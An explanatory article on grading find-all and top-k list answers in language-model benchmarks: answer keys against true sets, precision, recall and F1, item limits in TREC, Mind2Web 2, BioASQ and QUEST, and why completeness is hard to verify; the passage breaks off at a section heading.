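# Limits on the number of items in find-all tasks for evaluating language models, and why complete lists are hard to verify

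## What is a find-all task, and how is a list answer graded?

Researchers test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by giving them tasks and marking the answers. Many tasks have a single fact as their answer, which is easy to mark. The answer to a *find-all task* is a list of every item that meets a stated condition, such as every film a director made or every drug trial that began in a given year. Test designers often avoid such tasks or limit the number of items, because a grader can confirm that each item belongs on a list without learning whether the list is complete.

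A *fixed-number task* asks for a stated number of items and accepts any that meet the condition. For example, a model might be asked to name three novels by Agatha Christie, the English crime writer. The grader, a person or a program, has to confirm that Christie wrote each title, that each is a novel and that the three are different books, but doesn't need to know what else she wrote. The grader can tell whether the model gave too few titles by counting them. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a collection of 130 web-search tasks, has an error label for such shortfalls and illustrates it with an answer that gives one item where the task requested three. *AJ-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents grade other systems' work, took from that collection only tasks without a single correct answer, such as those that ask for three or five items out of many valid ones.

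If a question asks for all of Agatha Christie's novels, the grader needs the whole list and a rule about what belongs on it. Christie wrote 66 detective novels and six other novels under the name Mary Westmacott, so the right answer has 66 or 72 titles, depending on the rule. A grader who looked up the 66 detective titles one at a time would find no errors, but would still not know about the other six.

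"List her three best-selling novels" is harder to mark than the first version, although both ask for three titles. It is a *top-k task*, one that asks for the k items ranking highest on some measure, so the grader needs either sales figures for every novel or an existing ranking based on them. One overlooked bestseller changes the answer. Questions about the "cheapest" or the "largest" are top-k tasks with k = 1. For example, a question in *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a test of 900 research questions, asked which EU country off the Mediterranean transported the least freight in 2022, counting only countries that used all five modes of transport. Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent completed the find-all part by identifying every country that qualified, but it estimated tonnages it could not find, got the ranking wrong and gave the wrong country as its answer.

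### The answer key and the true set

An *item* is one separately gradable member of a list answer, here a title. The *answer key* is the list of items that the grader counts as correct; many papers call it the gold set. The *true set* is everything that meets the condition, whether or not the key includes it. People who write about list grading often use the key and the true set interchangeably, which is harmless only when they match.

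The answer key for a find-all task may differ from the true set of correct answers. Voorhees, in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, described an early large test of this kind, part of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One question about Franz Kafka was "What books did he author?" The organisers defined the true set as all the correct, distinct answers in a fixed collection of English news text, so it excluded any Kafka title that no article mentioned. They then built the key by *pooling*, which meant combining the correct responses of all the competing systems with the answers the human assessor had found while writing the question. The keys for the 55 questions averaged 8.8 items and ranged from 2 to 41. Voorhees called these items "known instances", since a key could miss correct answers that neither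 the systems nor the assessor had found.

Malaviya, Shaw and colleagues (2023) took the answer keys for *QUEST* from Wikipedia's category pages, and warned that a category can be missing entries that belong in it. A grader using such a key marks a correct item wrong if the key doesn't include it.

### Precision, recall, F1 and exact-set match

Write S for the set of items the model returned and G for the answer key. Vertical bars mean "the number of items in", and S ∩ G is the set of items that appear in both. Then:

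- precision = |S ∩ G| / |S|, the share of returned items that are correct
- recall = |S ∩ G| / |G|, the share of the correct items that the model returned
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two
- exact-set match = a pass if S = G, and otherwise a fail

Suppose the answer key has 10 items and the model returns 8, of which 6 are correct. Precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and recall is 6/10 = 0.60. F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35, or 0.67. The list fails exact-set match both because it omits four items in the key and because it includes two that are not in the key.

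F1 also equals 2|S ∩ G| / (|S| + |G|), here 12/18. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so F1 penalizes both returning very few titles and returning many wrong ones. A model that returns a single correct title against the same key has perfect precision and a recall of 0.10. An ordinary average would give it 0.55, while F1 gives it 0.18. A model that returns 100 titles, including all ten correct ones, also gets 0.18.

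Exact-set match gives no credit for a nearly correct list. Gupta and colleagues mention a response that lists the planets of the Solar System and adds Pluto. Its precision is 8/9, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.94, but it fails exact-set match. In their results, Gemini Deep Research Agent averaged an F1 of 81.9% but matched the key exactly on only 66.1% of the questions. The exact-match rate is the relevant figure for a user who will act on the list as though it were complete, but it can be too coarse for comparing systems. In *Ko-WideSearch*, Jeong (2026) asked twenty systems to fill in tables from Korean web sources, and half of them got fewer than one table in ten entirely right. Jeong therefore ranked them by an F1 score over rows, which separated the systems much better.

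An answer in the form of a table can be graded by cell, by row or as a whole. In *WideSearch*, Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked for every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 2010 to May 2025, with date, concert name, country, city and venue. The answer key has 533 rows of five cells, or 2,665 cells. An answer with one wrong venue gets 2,664 cells and 532 rows right, but fails as a table. Wong and colleagues call the score over cells "item-level F1". Jeong uses "Item-F1" for a score of whether the right rows are present, whatever their other cells contain. Only Jeong's version measures whether the model found the whole set, so the two scores are not comparable.

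The order of calculation also matters when scores are averaged over many questions. Suppose two questions each have ten items in the key. A model returns two items for the first, both correct, and fifty for the second, including all ten correct ones. F1 is 0.33 on each question, so the average F1 is 0.33. But average precision and average recall are both 0.60, so an F1 computed from those averages is 0.60, nearly double, even though the model did badly on both questions. *Dhara Bench* (2026), a test of passage search, and Gupta and colleagues both compute F1 for each question before averaging.

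If a model returns an empty list, its precision is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. *QO-Bench* (2026), which has 735 questions with list answers, leaves empty answers out of its precision and F1 averages and reports separately how often each system abstained. A grader could instead score empty answers as zero. A system that averages 0.80 on half the questions and returns nothing on the rest would get 0.80 under the first rule and 0.40 under the second. Recall is also undefined when the answer key is empty, and the TREC organisers dropped one list question after the assessor decided that it had no correct answers.

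### Why duplicates and variant names come first

All these formulas count members of sets, and a set holds each member once. A model's answer is text, which can list the same book twice under different names. For example, Christie's *And Then There Were None* has also circulated as *Ten Little Indians*. A grader that counts both titles credits the model with two books when it found only one. If the grader doesn't merge duplicates, recall can even exceed 1. An answer that repeats one correct title twelve times would score 12/10 against a ten-item key.

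The opposite mistake happens when the key has one title and the model gives the other. A grader that compares spellings counts the model's title as an extra item and the key's title as a missing one, so a single correct answer lowers both precision and recall. The table reworks the earlier example, with its ten-item key, to show how large these effects are.

| What the eight returned titles contain | Correct | Counted as returned | Precision | Recall | F1 |
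|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six different books in the key, two wrong titles | 6 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| As above, but one "wrong" title is another name for a seventh book in the key | 7 | 8 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Two of the six correct titles name the same book; the grader removes the repeat | 5 | 7 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| The same repeat, which the grader leaves in the count of returned items | 5 | 8 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

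The last two rows are both defensible. Gupta and colleagues define S as the set of distinct answers, so a repeat drops out before the division. Under the TREC rules, the assessor picked one of several equivalent responses to count as distinct, and the others got no credit but still counted in the denominator of precision. A repeat therefore lowered the system's precision, which seems fair if the user has to read the list. A test must state which rule it uses, because otherwise the same eight lines of text have two scores.

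Grading a list requires deciding which names match. Gupta and colleagues use a *judge model*, a language model that grades answers. For each entry in the key, it records whether the response contains that entry. It then lists any items in the response that are not in the key. Wong and colleagues use a judge model to match names in the column that identifies each row before they compare the two tables.

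Jeong matches answers mainly by fixed rules, under which "12,742 km" matches "12742" and a bare year matches a full date in that year. To measure what the rules missed, Jeong had a judge model recheck the names, places and free text they had rejected, and accept different spellings of the same Korean place. The row score rose by between 0.8 and 4.9 points for the nine systems reported, and most of the larger gains went to stronger systems. The rules had therefore rejected some correct answers, but not enough to explain the low scores. Matching can also be too loose. *And Then There Were None* is both a 1939 novel and a stage play, and a grader that checks only titles would accept the play in a list of novels.

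### Three kinds of item limit

"Item limit" can refer to the request, the answer key or the grading, and each has a different effect.

A limit on the number of items requested turns a find-all task into a fixed-number task, because the model only has to find that many. NIST's *List Task* (2002) describes the TREC list questions of 2001, which had such limits. One question was "What are 9 novels written by John Updike?", and a response could contain no more than nine titles. Recall against everything Updike wrote is not useful here, so the natural score is the number of correct, distinct titles divided by nine.

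A limit on the size of the answer key restricts which questions enter the test. Malaviya and colleagues kept only questions with between 2 and 20 answers, so that paid annotators could feasibly judge the relevance of each answer. This limit would have excluded the Taylor Swift question, with its 533 rows. The questions don't state how many answers there are. A system asked for odd-toed hoofed mammals of Africa from the Neogene period still has to find all of them in a collection of 325,505 entries.

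A benchmark can limit how many of the returned items it grades. *Dhara Bench* scores only the first k results, with k set at 3, 8, 10 or 20. Recall therefore cannot exceed min(k, |G|) / |G|, where |G| is the number of items in the answer key and min means the smaller of the two numbers. With a ten-item key and k = 3, a flawless system gets a recall of 0.30 and an F1 of 0.46. Precision is also capped when the key has fewer than k items, because it is divided by k. If the key has two passages and k is 20, precision is at most 0.10. A low score may therefore reflect the cutoff more than the system's performance.

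### Closed and open sets

Whether a grader can trust a recall score depends on the set of correct answers. A set is *closed* if an authoritative source, or the construction of the test, fixes its full membership. The planets of the Solar System are a closed set because the International Astronomical Union's definition leaves exactly eight. Many closed sets also need a date. Jeong's example is the nine low-cost airlines flying in Korea as of June 2026. Without the date, a new airline or a merger would make the answer key wrong.

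A test designer can also make a closed set from scratch. *Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval* (2026) uses an artificial collection of 50,000 entities, each with an explicit list of attributes. A program can compute exactly which entities satisfy any combination of attributes, so the answer key contains every correct item and no others.

A set is *open* if no source certifies its full membership. Gupta and colleagues mention a request for all semiconductor companies with a price-to-earnings ratio under 20 and "a presence in Southeast Asia". Share prices change daily, but the request could specify a date. "Presence" is harder to settle because it might mean a factory, a sales office or a single employee, and no register records all of these for every company. A careful researcher could still compile a long and accurate answer key, but it would list only known instances.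 If a model returned a company that wasn't on the key, the company might be a mistake or one the researcher missed.

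## What limits have test designers set, and what reasons do they give?

A test does not need a complete answer key if its score does not depend on how many correct items exist. This was true of the 2001 TREC list task, where each question, such as the one about nine Updike novels, named a target number of items that was also the maximum for a response. TREC's *QA List Task*, a slide summarizing the rules, lists the number of questions as 25 and gives a second example, which asks for four US cities with a "Shubert" theater.

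### TREC's target numbers

Suppose a system returns nine titles, seven of which are different Updike novels. Dividing those seven by the target of nine gives 0.78, however many of his novels the searched documents mention. The system's recall would be 0.78 if they mention nine, 0.47 if they mention fifteen and 0.35 if they mention twenty, and nobody could tell which figure was right without finding every Updike novel mentioned in the documents.

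The score depends on the cap as well as the target. The cap stops a system from listing a hundred titles and getting full marks for the nine correct ones among them, because every wrong title takes a place that a correct one could have had. A short list also loses marks, so five titles, all correct, have a precision of 1 but score only 5/9, or 0.56.

NIST's assessors wrote the questions and chose each target number so that the collection contained at least that many items. An assessor who had found nine Updike novels could set the target at nine and stop looking, because this score requires only that a perfect score be possible. A recall score would require evidence that there was no tenth novel.

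The assessors also chose targets so that no single document contained enough items, although one document could supply several. The slide gives no reason for having targets, but TREC's *Proceedings* (2001) say the overall task was meant to make systems assemble their answers from several documents and tell the items apart. Copying nine titles from one article would not have shown that a system could do this.

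Other researchers could not easily reuse the list task's results to score new systems. For its main question-answering task, NIST had judgments and answer patterns that could help with this. It has no equivalent for the list task, because an assessor must judge each list as a whole, including repeats. NIST does publish the answers that assessors found while writing the questions, but a new system might return a correct answer that is not among them, and someone would have to check it.

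The list task ran again the next year with a stricter format. In *Overview of the TREC 2002 Question Answering Track*, Voorhees (2003) reports that each answer string now had to contain only the answer, whereas systems could previously return a snippet of text containing it. Exact answers make items easier to count, since a snippet might mention two novels. By 2004, list questions such as Voorhees's example about Kafka's books did not specify a target number of items.

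### Mind2Web 2's rule on "cheapest" and "list all"

A target number works only when any qualifying items will satisfy the request. If the request is for the cheapest flight or every open job, a test designer has to decide whether to include the task at all. *Mind2Web 2*, a collection of web-search tasks, has a rule that its tasks "should avoid reliance on global or overly general qualifiers", such as "cheapest", "list all" and "top-k". A global qualifier concerns every candidate, including those the answer leaves out. The rule makes an exception for conditions that a grader can verify, for instance from a fixed set of web pages or a fixed correct answer.

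The paper gives no separate reason for this rule, but lists it among constraints meant to keep tasks practical and focused on web search and to make grading reliable. Another constraint in the list, that the grader must be able to check each claim on a single web page, helps to explain the rule. To check that a sofa is the cheapest on sale, the grader must compare its price with the price of every other sofa, so the claim usually fails this condition unless some page has the full ranking.

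The designers also wanted tasks whose answers change over time, which makes a fixed answer key hard to maintain. They counted 57 tasks as explicitly time-varying because these involved relative dates or information such as product prices. They collected the agents' answers between April and June 2025, so a key listing every suitable product on sale in April could have been out of date before the last answers came in.

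Each task has a *rubric tree* instead of an answer key. The tree is a set of yes-or-no checks arranged in branches. Each check at the end of a branch scores 0 or 1, and these scores are combined up the tree into a score for the whole answer. Some branches are critical. If a critical branch fails, the branch above it scores 0. If all the critical branches pass, the branch above them scores the average of its non-critical branches, or 1 if it has none.

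The paper illustrates this with a request for five pieces of furniture within a budget. The budget is critical and the individual pieces are not, so an answer with four of the five pieces right scores 0.8 if it keeps to the budget and 0 if it goes over. Each piece must meet all its own requirements, so a wardrobe that fails one of them scores 0. The designers reasoned that an item that meets only some of the criteria is usually of no practical use to the person who asked for it.

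The person who writes the rubric needs to know how many branches to average. A request for five pieces of furniture gives that number, and the script can then accept any five that qualify. If the task instead asked for every suitable piece, the writer would have to find them all first and give each its own branch. The tree would then contain an answer key, which, like any answer key, could omit some items.

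A separate script grades each task, using OpenAI's o4-mini as the judge model. The model first extracts details such as names, prices and links from the answer. It then checks each statement, either by simple logic or against the text and a screenshot of the page the answer cites. If that page is irrelevant or won't load, the statement fails. Neither step looks for items the answer left out. For example, the judge can confirm from a shop's page that a sofa costs $220, but not whether another shop sells one for less.

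These checks were very accurate on the claims they covered. A human evaluator repeated 720 of them, drawn from two answers to each of 15 tasks, and disagreed with the judge model on 35. A second reviewer found that the evaluator was mistaken in 27 of those cases. Of the other eight, three were errors by the judge, four arose because a web page hid the relevant text in a collapsed section, and one came from two sources that gave different years. Excluding the conflict between sources, the judge was wrong on 7 of 720 checks, or about 1%. The evaluator also accepted all 15 rubrics, with small reservations about partial credit in two. But the 1% error rate covers only checks already in a rubric, so it doesn't account for correct items that the rubric's writer missed.

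### How annotators applied the rule

Three groups of people applied the rule in turn. Proposers had a list of things to avoid, including "cheapest" and "best" where nobody could reliably verify the answer. Refiners could keep a "list all" or "top-k" task if they made sure its answer was verifiable, and they had to draft an outline of the expected answer. Validators then completed each task from start to finish. A task entered the benchmark only after at least two validators independently approved it.

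The rule therefore doesn't ban find-all tasks. The instructions for labelling errors mention a request for the K-pop songs in the video game *Just Dance* and another for a complete list of character abilities in *Marvel Rivals*. A reviewer could verify the first against an official track list and the second against the game's documentation, provided that the task specifies the edition or date.

Under the same instructions, annotators were to label a response incomplete only if an omission was "immediately noticeable", such as three steps where the task requested five. In one example, the task concerned Nobel Prize winners from 2004 to 2024, and ChatGPT Search stopped at 2014, so the ten-year gap was clear from the question alone.

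The paper classes an answer that breaks an instruction to "find all" as a *criteria violation* rather than as incomplete. That label also covers purchases over budget and wrong facts. The paper's figures for incompleteness therefore do not measure how often agents missed items in find-all tasks. Annotators would also have needed a reliable answer key to count those omissions.

The rule doesn't limit the number of items a task may request. A request for any fifty qualifying products would comply with it, but a request for the single cheapest product might not. The people who wrote the individual tasks chose how many items to request, such as the three or five in tasks that *AJ-Bench* took from the collection. The designers also allowed some answers that are too long to check quickly. The average rubric has 34 yes-or-no checks and the largest has 357, although one item can account for several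 checks.

### Tests that do state a number

The tightest limit is one item. According to *Mind2Web 2*, many web-search tests contain only questions with predefined answers that don't change, often a single string, so that a program can grade them. In its main example, OpenAI's BrowseComp, an agent may have to search hundreds of pages to answer a question, but the grader only has to compare the result with a short, unambiguous answer. *Mind2Web 2* argues that this choice makes the questions systematically different from the ones people really ask.

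Tests that accept longer answers have no common maximum. The sets in Jeong's *Ko-WideSearch* have 8 to 40 members, while the answer key for the Taylor Swift question in *WideSearch* has 533 rows. Two older projects publish explicit limits and give some explanation for them, but their reasons have little in common.

BioASQ, an annual competition in biomedical question answering, includes list questions such as "Which are the Raf kinase inhibitors?", which asks for substances that block a family of enzymes. The 2026 guidelines in BioASQ's *Participants Area* allow a system to return at most 100 entries, each up to 100 characters long. They give no reason for either limit.

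BioASQ's *Evaluation Framework Specifications*, written for the first competition, proposed the same two figures as an example of a limit that might be needed "for practical purposes". It doesn't explain what those purposes are for list answers. It uses the same phrase about limits on the articles and text snippets that systems retrieve, and there it gives the example of preventing malicious attacks on BioASQ's servers. The limit on articles and snippets has since fallen from the proposed 100 to 10, while the limit on list answers is still 100.

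Like TREC's limit, BioASQ's applies to the items returned, but it affects scores much less. BioASQ grades lists by F1, which already penalizes padding, and a maximum of 100 items leaves plenty of room for a correct answer of ordinary length. The limit would lower the best possible recall only if the answer key had more than 100 items.

Biomedical experts write BioASQ's answer keys, then examine the systems' answers and improve the keys before the official results come out. The limit doesn't ensure that the keys are complete, and the organisers don't rely on it for that.

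*QUEST* limits each answer key to between 2 and 20 items to save human labour. Malaviya and colleagues paid annotators to judge each entry and mark the sentences in its Wikipedia article that showed it belonged. The articles on books average 655 words, so checking 20 books for one question meant reading about 13,000 words.

The annotators did this work only for films and books. It took a long time, and the questions on plants and animals needed more scientific knowledge than the annotators had. The limit of 20 nevertheless applies to all four subjects. The average answer key has 10.5 entries, and the keys for plants and animals are somewhat longer than those for films and books.

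Malaviya and colleagues argue that *QUEST*'s limit is realistic in one respect, since people may want only a limited number of search results. They also acknowledge that their questions don't represent searches with many more answers. A system could do well on *QUEST* and still fail on a question with several hundred answers.

Keeping the lists short made it feasible for annotators to check the entries. They could reject entries taken from Wikipedia's categories that didn't fit, but they were not asked to search other articles for entries missing from those categories. A checked list could therefore still be incomplete.

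Test designers who don't use human annotators have less need for such a limit. Malaviya and colleagues describe RoMQA, a dataset from the same period whose questions can have large answer sets. Its designers relied on automatically labelled Wikipedia sentences instead of human annotators. The labels are usually right but may miss many facts, so the longer answer keys may have more gaps.

*QUEST* has another size limit, and this one concerns completeness. Some of its questions subtract one category from another, such as trees of the northwestern United States that don't grow in Canada. For these, Malaviya and colleagues required the first category to have fewer than 200 entries and the second fewer than 10,000, because very large Wikipedia categories tend to have entries missing. A gap in the first category removes a correct answer from the key. If a northwestern tree also grows in Canada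 but is missing from the Canadian category, it wrongly stays in the key, and a system that correctly leaves it out loses recall.

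## Why can a grader check each item but not that the list is complete?

*QUEST*'s annotators checked the entries on a list, which takes different evidence from checking that none are missing. One good source can show that an item qualifies, but to show that the list is complete, a grader has to rule out everything that isn't on it.

### The two claims written out

Write Q(x) for "x meets the condition", S for the set of items the model returned, and D for everything that could be an item. For a perfect answer, two statements are true:

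- every returned item is correct: for every x in S, Q(x)
- the list is complete: for every x in D, if Q(x), then x is in S

Both statements begin with "for every", but S is short and the grader already has it. The grader needs only one page showing that each member of S qualifies, so a list of eight titles takes about eight lookups. D is usually far larger. In *QUEST*'s collection, for example, a list of eight leaves 325,497 other entries that might qualify.

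The second statement means that no x outside S satisfies Q(x), so a single missing item disproves it. A grader who knows of a ninth title can fail the list, but not knowing of one doesn't show that the list is complete.

A failed search for evidence about a candidate doesn't show whether it belongs on the list either. *CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) adapts questions from four existing tests to a fixed collection of 553 million documents. Under its rules, a failed search is no reason to include or exclude a candidate. The rules exclude one only if a document shows that it fails a condition. In the paper's questions about sets and totals, about 35% of the facts in the supporting arguments rule candidates out.

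No general rule determines which novels Agatha Christie wrote, so a grader checking that a list of them is complete has to go through the candidates or rely on someone who has already done so. When a general rule does exist, a claim about every member of a set can be easy to prove, even if the set is infinite. For example, no even number above 2 is prime, because 2 divides them all.

### How far the parallel with NP and coNP goes

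Complexity theory, the study of how much work computing problems take, has a similar asymmetry. A yes-or-no problem is in the class *NP* if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in *coNP* if every "no" does. For example, you can prove that a round trip through forty cities can be shorter than 5,000 km by showing a route and adding up the distances. To prove that it can't, you have to account for every possible route, and nobody knows a short way to do this that always works. Most researchers believe there isn't one, but this is unproved.

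The question "Is anything missing from this list?" is like the question about the route. Finding one missing item proves that the list is incomplete, but proving that it is complete requires ruling out every other possible item.

The route problem and the bed frame problem differ in what the computer is given. The forty cities and the distances between them are part of the route problem, so a computer could in principle try every route. A computer could also find the cheapest bed frame in one pass through a file of every frame on sale and its price, but nobody has that file. Faster computers would help with the routes, but they wouldn't show a grader which shops it had missed.

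Database theorists have studied what a program can compute without such a file. Abiteboul and Vianu (1997), in *Queries and computation on the Web*, modelled the Web as an infinite set of objects. Hartig (2012), in *SPARQL for a Web of Linked Data*, adapted their approach to pages of structured data. In Hartig's model, a program discovers pages by looking up addresses and has no complete list of working addresses. The number of pages can be infinite because some servers generate them on request. One project offered a page for each whole number, with a link to the next.

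*Foundations of Traversal Based Query Execution over Linked Data* (2011) calls a query *finitely computable* if some program always stops with the full answer, and *eventually computable* if some program reports every correct item sooner or later but may never stop. Spielmann, Tyszkiewicz and Van den Bussche point out in *Distributed Computation of Web Queries using Automata* that when a query is only eventually computable, the user can never be sure that all the output has arrived.

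Hartig proved that whether a query can be computed over the whole Web depends on whether it is *monotonic*, meaning that extra data can add answers but never remove any. Monotonic queries that can have answers are eventually computable but not finitely computable, while other queries are not even eventually computable. A simple "list all" request is monotonic, because a new page can only add items. A request for the cheapest item is not monotonic, because a new page with a lower price makes the old answer wrong, so a program that can't take back its output can never safely name the cheapest item.

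These results assume an idealised Web that may be infinite and doesn't change during the search. The real Web changes, which makes the grader's job harder. The results also suggest limiting a question to a fixed set of starting pages. If the program follows no links from those pages, the search ends and the answer is complete for them.

### Why "cheapest" and "top three" need a complete search

Suppose a model has to find the cheapest white bed frame on sale today, and it returns one for $89 with a link to the shop. The shop's page shows that the product is a white bed frame and costs $89, but it doesn't show whether any other white bed frame costs less. To check that, a grader must confirm that a complete list of white bed frames under $89 would be empty, so the request for one item contains a find-all task.

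The grader might check five other shops and find no white bed frame below $95. This fits the model's answer, but a shop the grader didn't check could be selling one for $79. A page headed "our cheapest white bed frame" covers only one shop, and a price-comparison site covers only the shops it tracks.

The same reasoning applies to any top-k task. If a model lists the three cheapest frames at $89, $92 and $95, the grader must verify that no other frame costs less than $95. An overlooked frame at $90 would make the answer wrong, but one at $120 would not. A top-k task is therefore easier to grade than a find-all task in one respect, since only omissions that rank above the cutoff matter. But the grader also needs a price for every serious candidate, just as the *DeepSearchQA* question about freight required a tonnage for every qualifying country.

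Databases have the same weakness. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a query for the astronomer who discovered the most planets. If the database lacks Geoffrey Marcy, it may return someone else, with no sign that anything is wrong.

| Request | What individual pages can show | What the grader must know about everything else |
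|---|---|---|
| Name three white bed frames | Each is a white bed frame | Nothing |
| List all white bed frames | Each is a white bed frame | No unlisted product is one |
| Find the cheapest | Its price | No other costs less |
| Find the three cheapest | Their prices | No other costs less than the dearest of the three |
| Count the white bed frames | Each one counted is a white bed frame | None is left uncounted |

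Even a question with a single answer can depend on completeness, because accepting only one answer means assuming that no other answer fits. For *Browsing Lost Unformed Recollections*, CH-Wang, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) collected 573 questions from people trying to remember the name of something, such as a book with a snowman on its cover. A second person then searched for each answer and judged whether it was the only valid one they had discovered, but they could not rule out answers they hadn't found. The risk of missing a valid answer is small when a question gives several specific details, since few other books will match them all, but a "list all" question doesn't have this protection.

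Some tests keep the word "cheapest" but narrow what it covers. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) tests AI agents on 136 popular websites. The instructions for its judge model require agents to "go through the sort function" for words such as "cheapest" and "highest-rated". The judge can then check whether the agent sorted a shop's bed frames by price, which is much easier than checking every shop. This check relies on the shop's labels, and a frame listed as "ivory" might not appear under "white". *WebMall* (2025) has agents look for the cheapest product in four simulated shops. The designers control every price, so the grader can know the right answer, even though the best agent tested completed fewer than 55% of these tasks.

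### Closed and open worlds

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, distinguished two ways to interpret a missing database entry. Under the *closed-world assumption*, anything that doesn't follow from the database is false. If an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, then flight 103 doesn't fly that route. Under the *open-world assumption*, a missing entry shows only that the database lacks the information.

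Reiter illustrated the difference with four teachers, a to d, and three students, A to C. The database records that a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer to "Who does not teach B?" is c and d. Under the open-world assumption, the same query returns no names, because the database contains no statement that c or d doesn't teach B. Someone could add the missing negative facts, but even this small example has eight of them against four positive ones, and a large database would have far too many to enter.

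Reiter warned that leaving them out "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented", although he thought this was justified in most applications. An airline can reasonably assume that its record of its own flights is complete. A grader who marks an item wrong because the answer key lacks it assumes that the key is complete, often with less justification. *Getting It All from the Crowd* (Trushkowsky, Kraska and colleagues, 2012) found that the assumption fails when a database gets its entries by asking people online. Even a simple query then has no clear meaning, because more answers may still arrive.

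A later abstract, *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (Reiter, 1981), separated three assumptions that are easy to confuse: that the database contains every individual that exists, that different names refer to different individuals, and that any fact that doesn't follow from the database is false. Each can fail in an answer key for Christie's novels, because the source might lack a novel, list one novel under two titles, or include a novel without recording that Christie wrote it. A grader who checked only that the source had an entry for every novel would miss the other two problems.

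Neither assumption suits a database that is complete in some areas and patchy in others. Razniewski and colleagues explain that a strict open-world reading never allows the answer "no", while a closed-world reading gives "no" even where the data is missing. They describe a solution that treats parts of the database as closed and leaves the rest open. Two kinds of statement can mark the closed parts.

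A *completeness assertion* states that a database has every entry of a certain kind. Suppose a database names eight people whom Marie Curie advised, and Louis de Broglie is not among them. A user can conclude from his absence that she did not advise him only if the database also asserts that the list is complete. Such assertions already exist on the Web, for example on cast lists in the film database IMDb.

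A *cardinality assertion* gives the number of items that exist without naming them. If a source states that Curie won 37 awards and a database has two of them, the database's recall is 2/37, or about 5%. A grader could use such a count to check completeness without a full answer key. If a reliable source states that Christie wrote 66 detective novels, and a model returns 66 different titles that are all correct, the list is complete. The grader still has to check each title, because a list with one wrong title and one omission also has 66 entries.

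With either kind of assertion, one page can support the claim that nothing is missing from the list. The burden of proof then falls on whoever compiled the list or made the count, and the grader has to decide whether that person or organisation was in a position to know.

### The evaluation paradox

For many questions about the Web, no such source exists. In *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox*, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that a grader needs a complete answer key to judge whether a model has found everything, but the features that make the search hard for the model also prevent people from producing that key. Their example is a request for all of Taylor Swift's songs, where the grader does not know whether the model's list is complete.

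It is hard to verify that a list is complete for two reasons. The relevant information is scattered across many loosely connected sites, and no single page has the whole answer. There is also no principled rule for when to stop searching, because neither a model nor a human annotator can tell whether the next search will turn up something new. Paying an annotator to search for longer may improve the answer key, but it doesn't show that the key is complete.

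Their main example concerns KAF, a virtual singer. The question is whether she has presented any radio shows and, if so, which ran for the most episodes. In their pilot, one annotator answered that there were none, and another found a short series. A more thorough check later found several series with far more episodes.

Both annotators' answers assumed that they hadn't missed any shows. One said she had never hosted a show, which was disproved when someone found one. The other named her longest show, but someone later found a longer one. That later check may also have missed something, so its answer is the best so far but not necessarily right. If the test had used either annotator's answer as its key, a model that found the longer series would have been marked wrong.

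Wu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the difficulty of the task, not to human error. That is only partly convincing, because a more careful search did find the other series, so the first annotator may have stopped too soon. But even a more diligent annotator would have had no way of knowing when to stop. The example is a single question from a pilot, so it shows how the problem arises but not how common it is.

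Annotators can also partly make up for the lack of a stopping rule by estimating how many items remain undiscovered. Razniewski and colleagues review statistical methods that base this estimate on how often searchers find the same items again. The more repeats they find, the fewer items probably remain. When researchers tried such methods on Wikidata, a large public database, the estimates settled on the true total for five of eight classes. An annotator could use such an estimate to decide when more searching is no longer worthwhile, but it would not rule out a single missing item, such as an obscure radio show.

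### Are find-all tasks ill-posed, or only some of them?

Wu and colleagues go further and call exhaustive search tasks "fundamentally ill-posed for evaluation". This holds only for open sets, because their argument depends on no single page having the complete answer. Some find-all tasks do have such a page. For example, a grader can check a list of the planets against one page without searching the whole Web.

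The VERITAS paper itself supports this reply. It later attributes the problem to the limits of human annotation, not to the goal of testing exhaustive search. The VERITAS benchmark replaces the full list with a search for an item that a program can check. At its easiest level, agents go through all the models that one author has published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. That author's page lists the models, so a test designer could save the page on a given day and use it to grade an ordinary "list all" question.

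Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues make a similar distinction. They accept a set as complete if a document lists all its members or gives their number, or if the question fixes a range of candidates and someone has checked them all. Otherwise, an AI agent searches for further candidates, a second agent tries to find any it missed, a third checks the evidence and a human reviews the result. They describe accepting a set after this process as a best-effort judgment, not proof.

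This caution is striking because their collection is fixed. Someone could in principle read all 553 million documents and check whether a list is complete, but in practice nobody will.

Their keys still seem usable. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol matched the expected answer exactly on 64 of the 71 questions adapted from *DeepSearchQA*, 39 of which have sets as answers. If the keys had often lacked items that the model could find, it would have matched fewer answers. An exact match can't reveal items missing from both the model's answer and the key, which is a real possibility because AI agents also did much of the work on the keys.

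Wu and colleagues are right that a grader can't certify a list as complete when the set is open. But "ill-posed" is too strong for a question like the one about KAF, which has a definite answer even if nobody can be sure of having found it. The term fits better when the condition itself is vague. One example, from Razniewski and colleagues, is Albert Einstein's hobbies. He played the violin, but it is unclear whether going for walks or eating chocolate should count, so there is no true set for a list to match. Limiting the question to hobbies he pursued in a registered association would give it a definite answer, but a grader would still need the membership records of every association he might have joined.

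## What happens to scores when the answer key misses items?

A system that finds every correct item loses marks if the answer key omits some of them. The size of the loss depends on c, the share of the true set that the key covers. We assume for now that everything in the key is correct.

A perfect list contains the whole true set and nothing else. If the key contains a share c of that set, the list's measured precision is c. Its recall is 1 because it includes everything in the key, so its F1 is 2c/(1 + c). That F1 is 0.95 when the key covers 90% of the true set, 0.89 at 80%, and 0.67 at 50%. A perfect list fails exact-set match if the key lacks even one item, while a list with exactly the same gaps as the key passes.

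### How gaps can reverse a ranking

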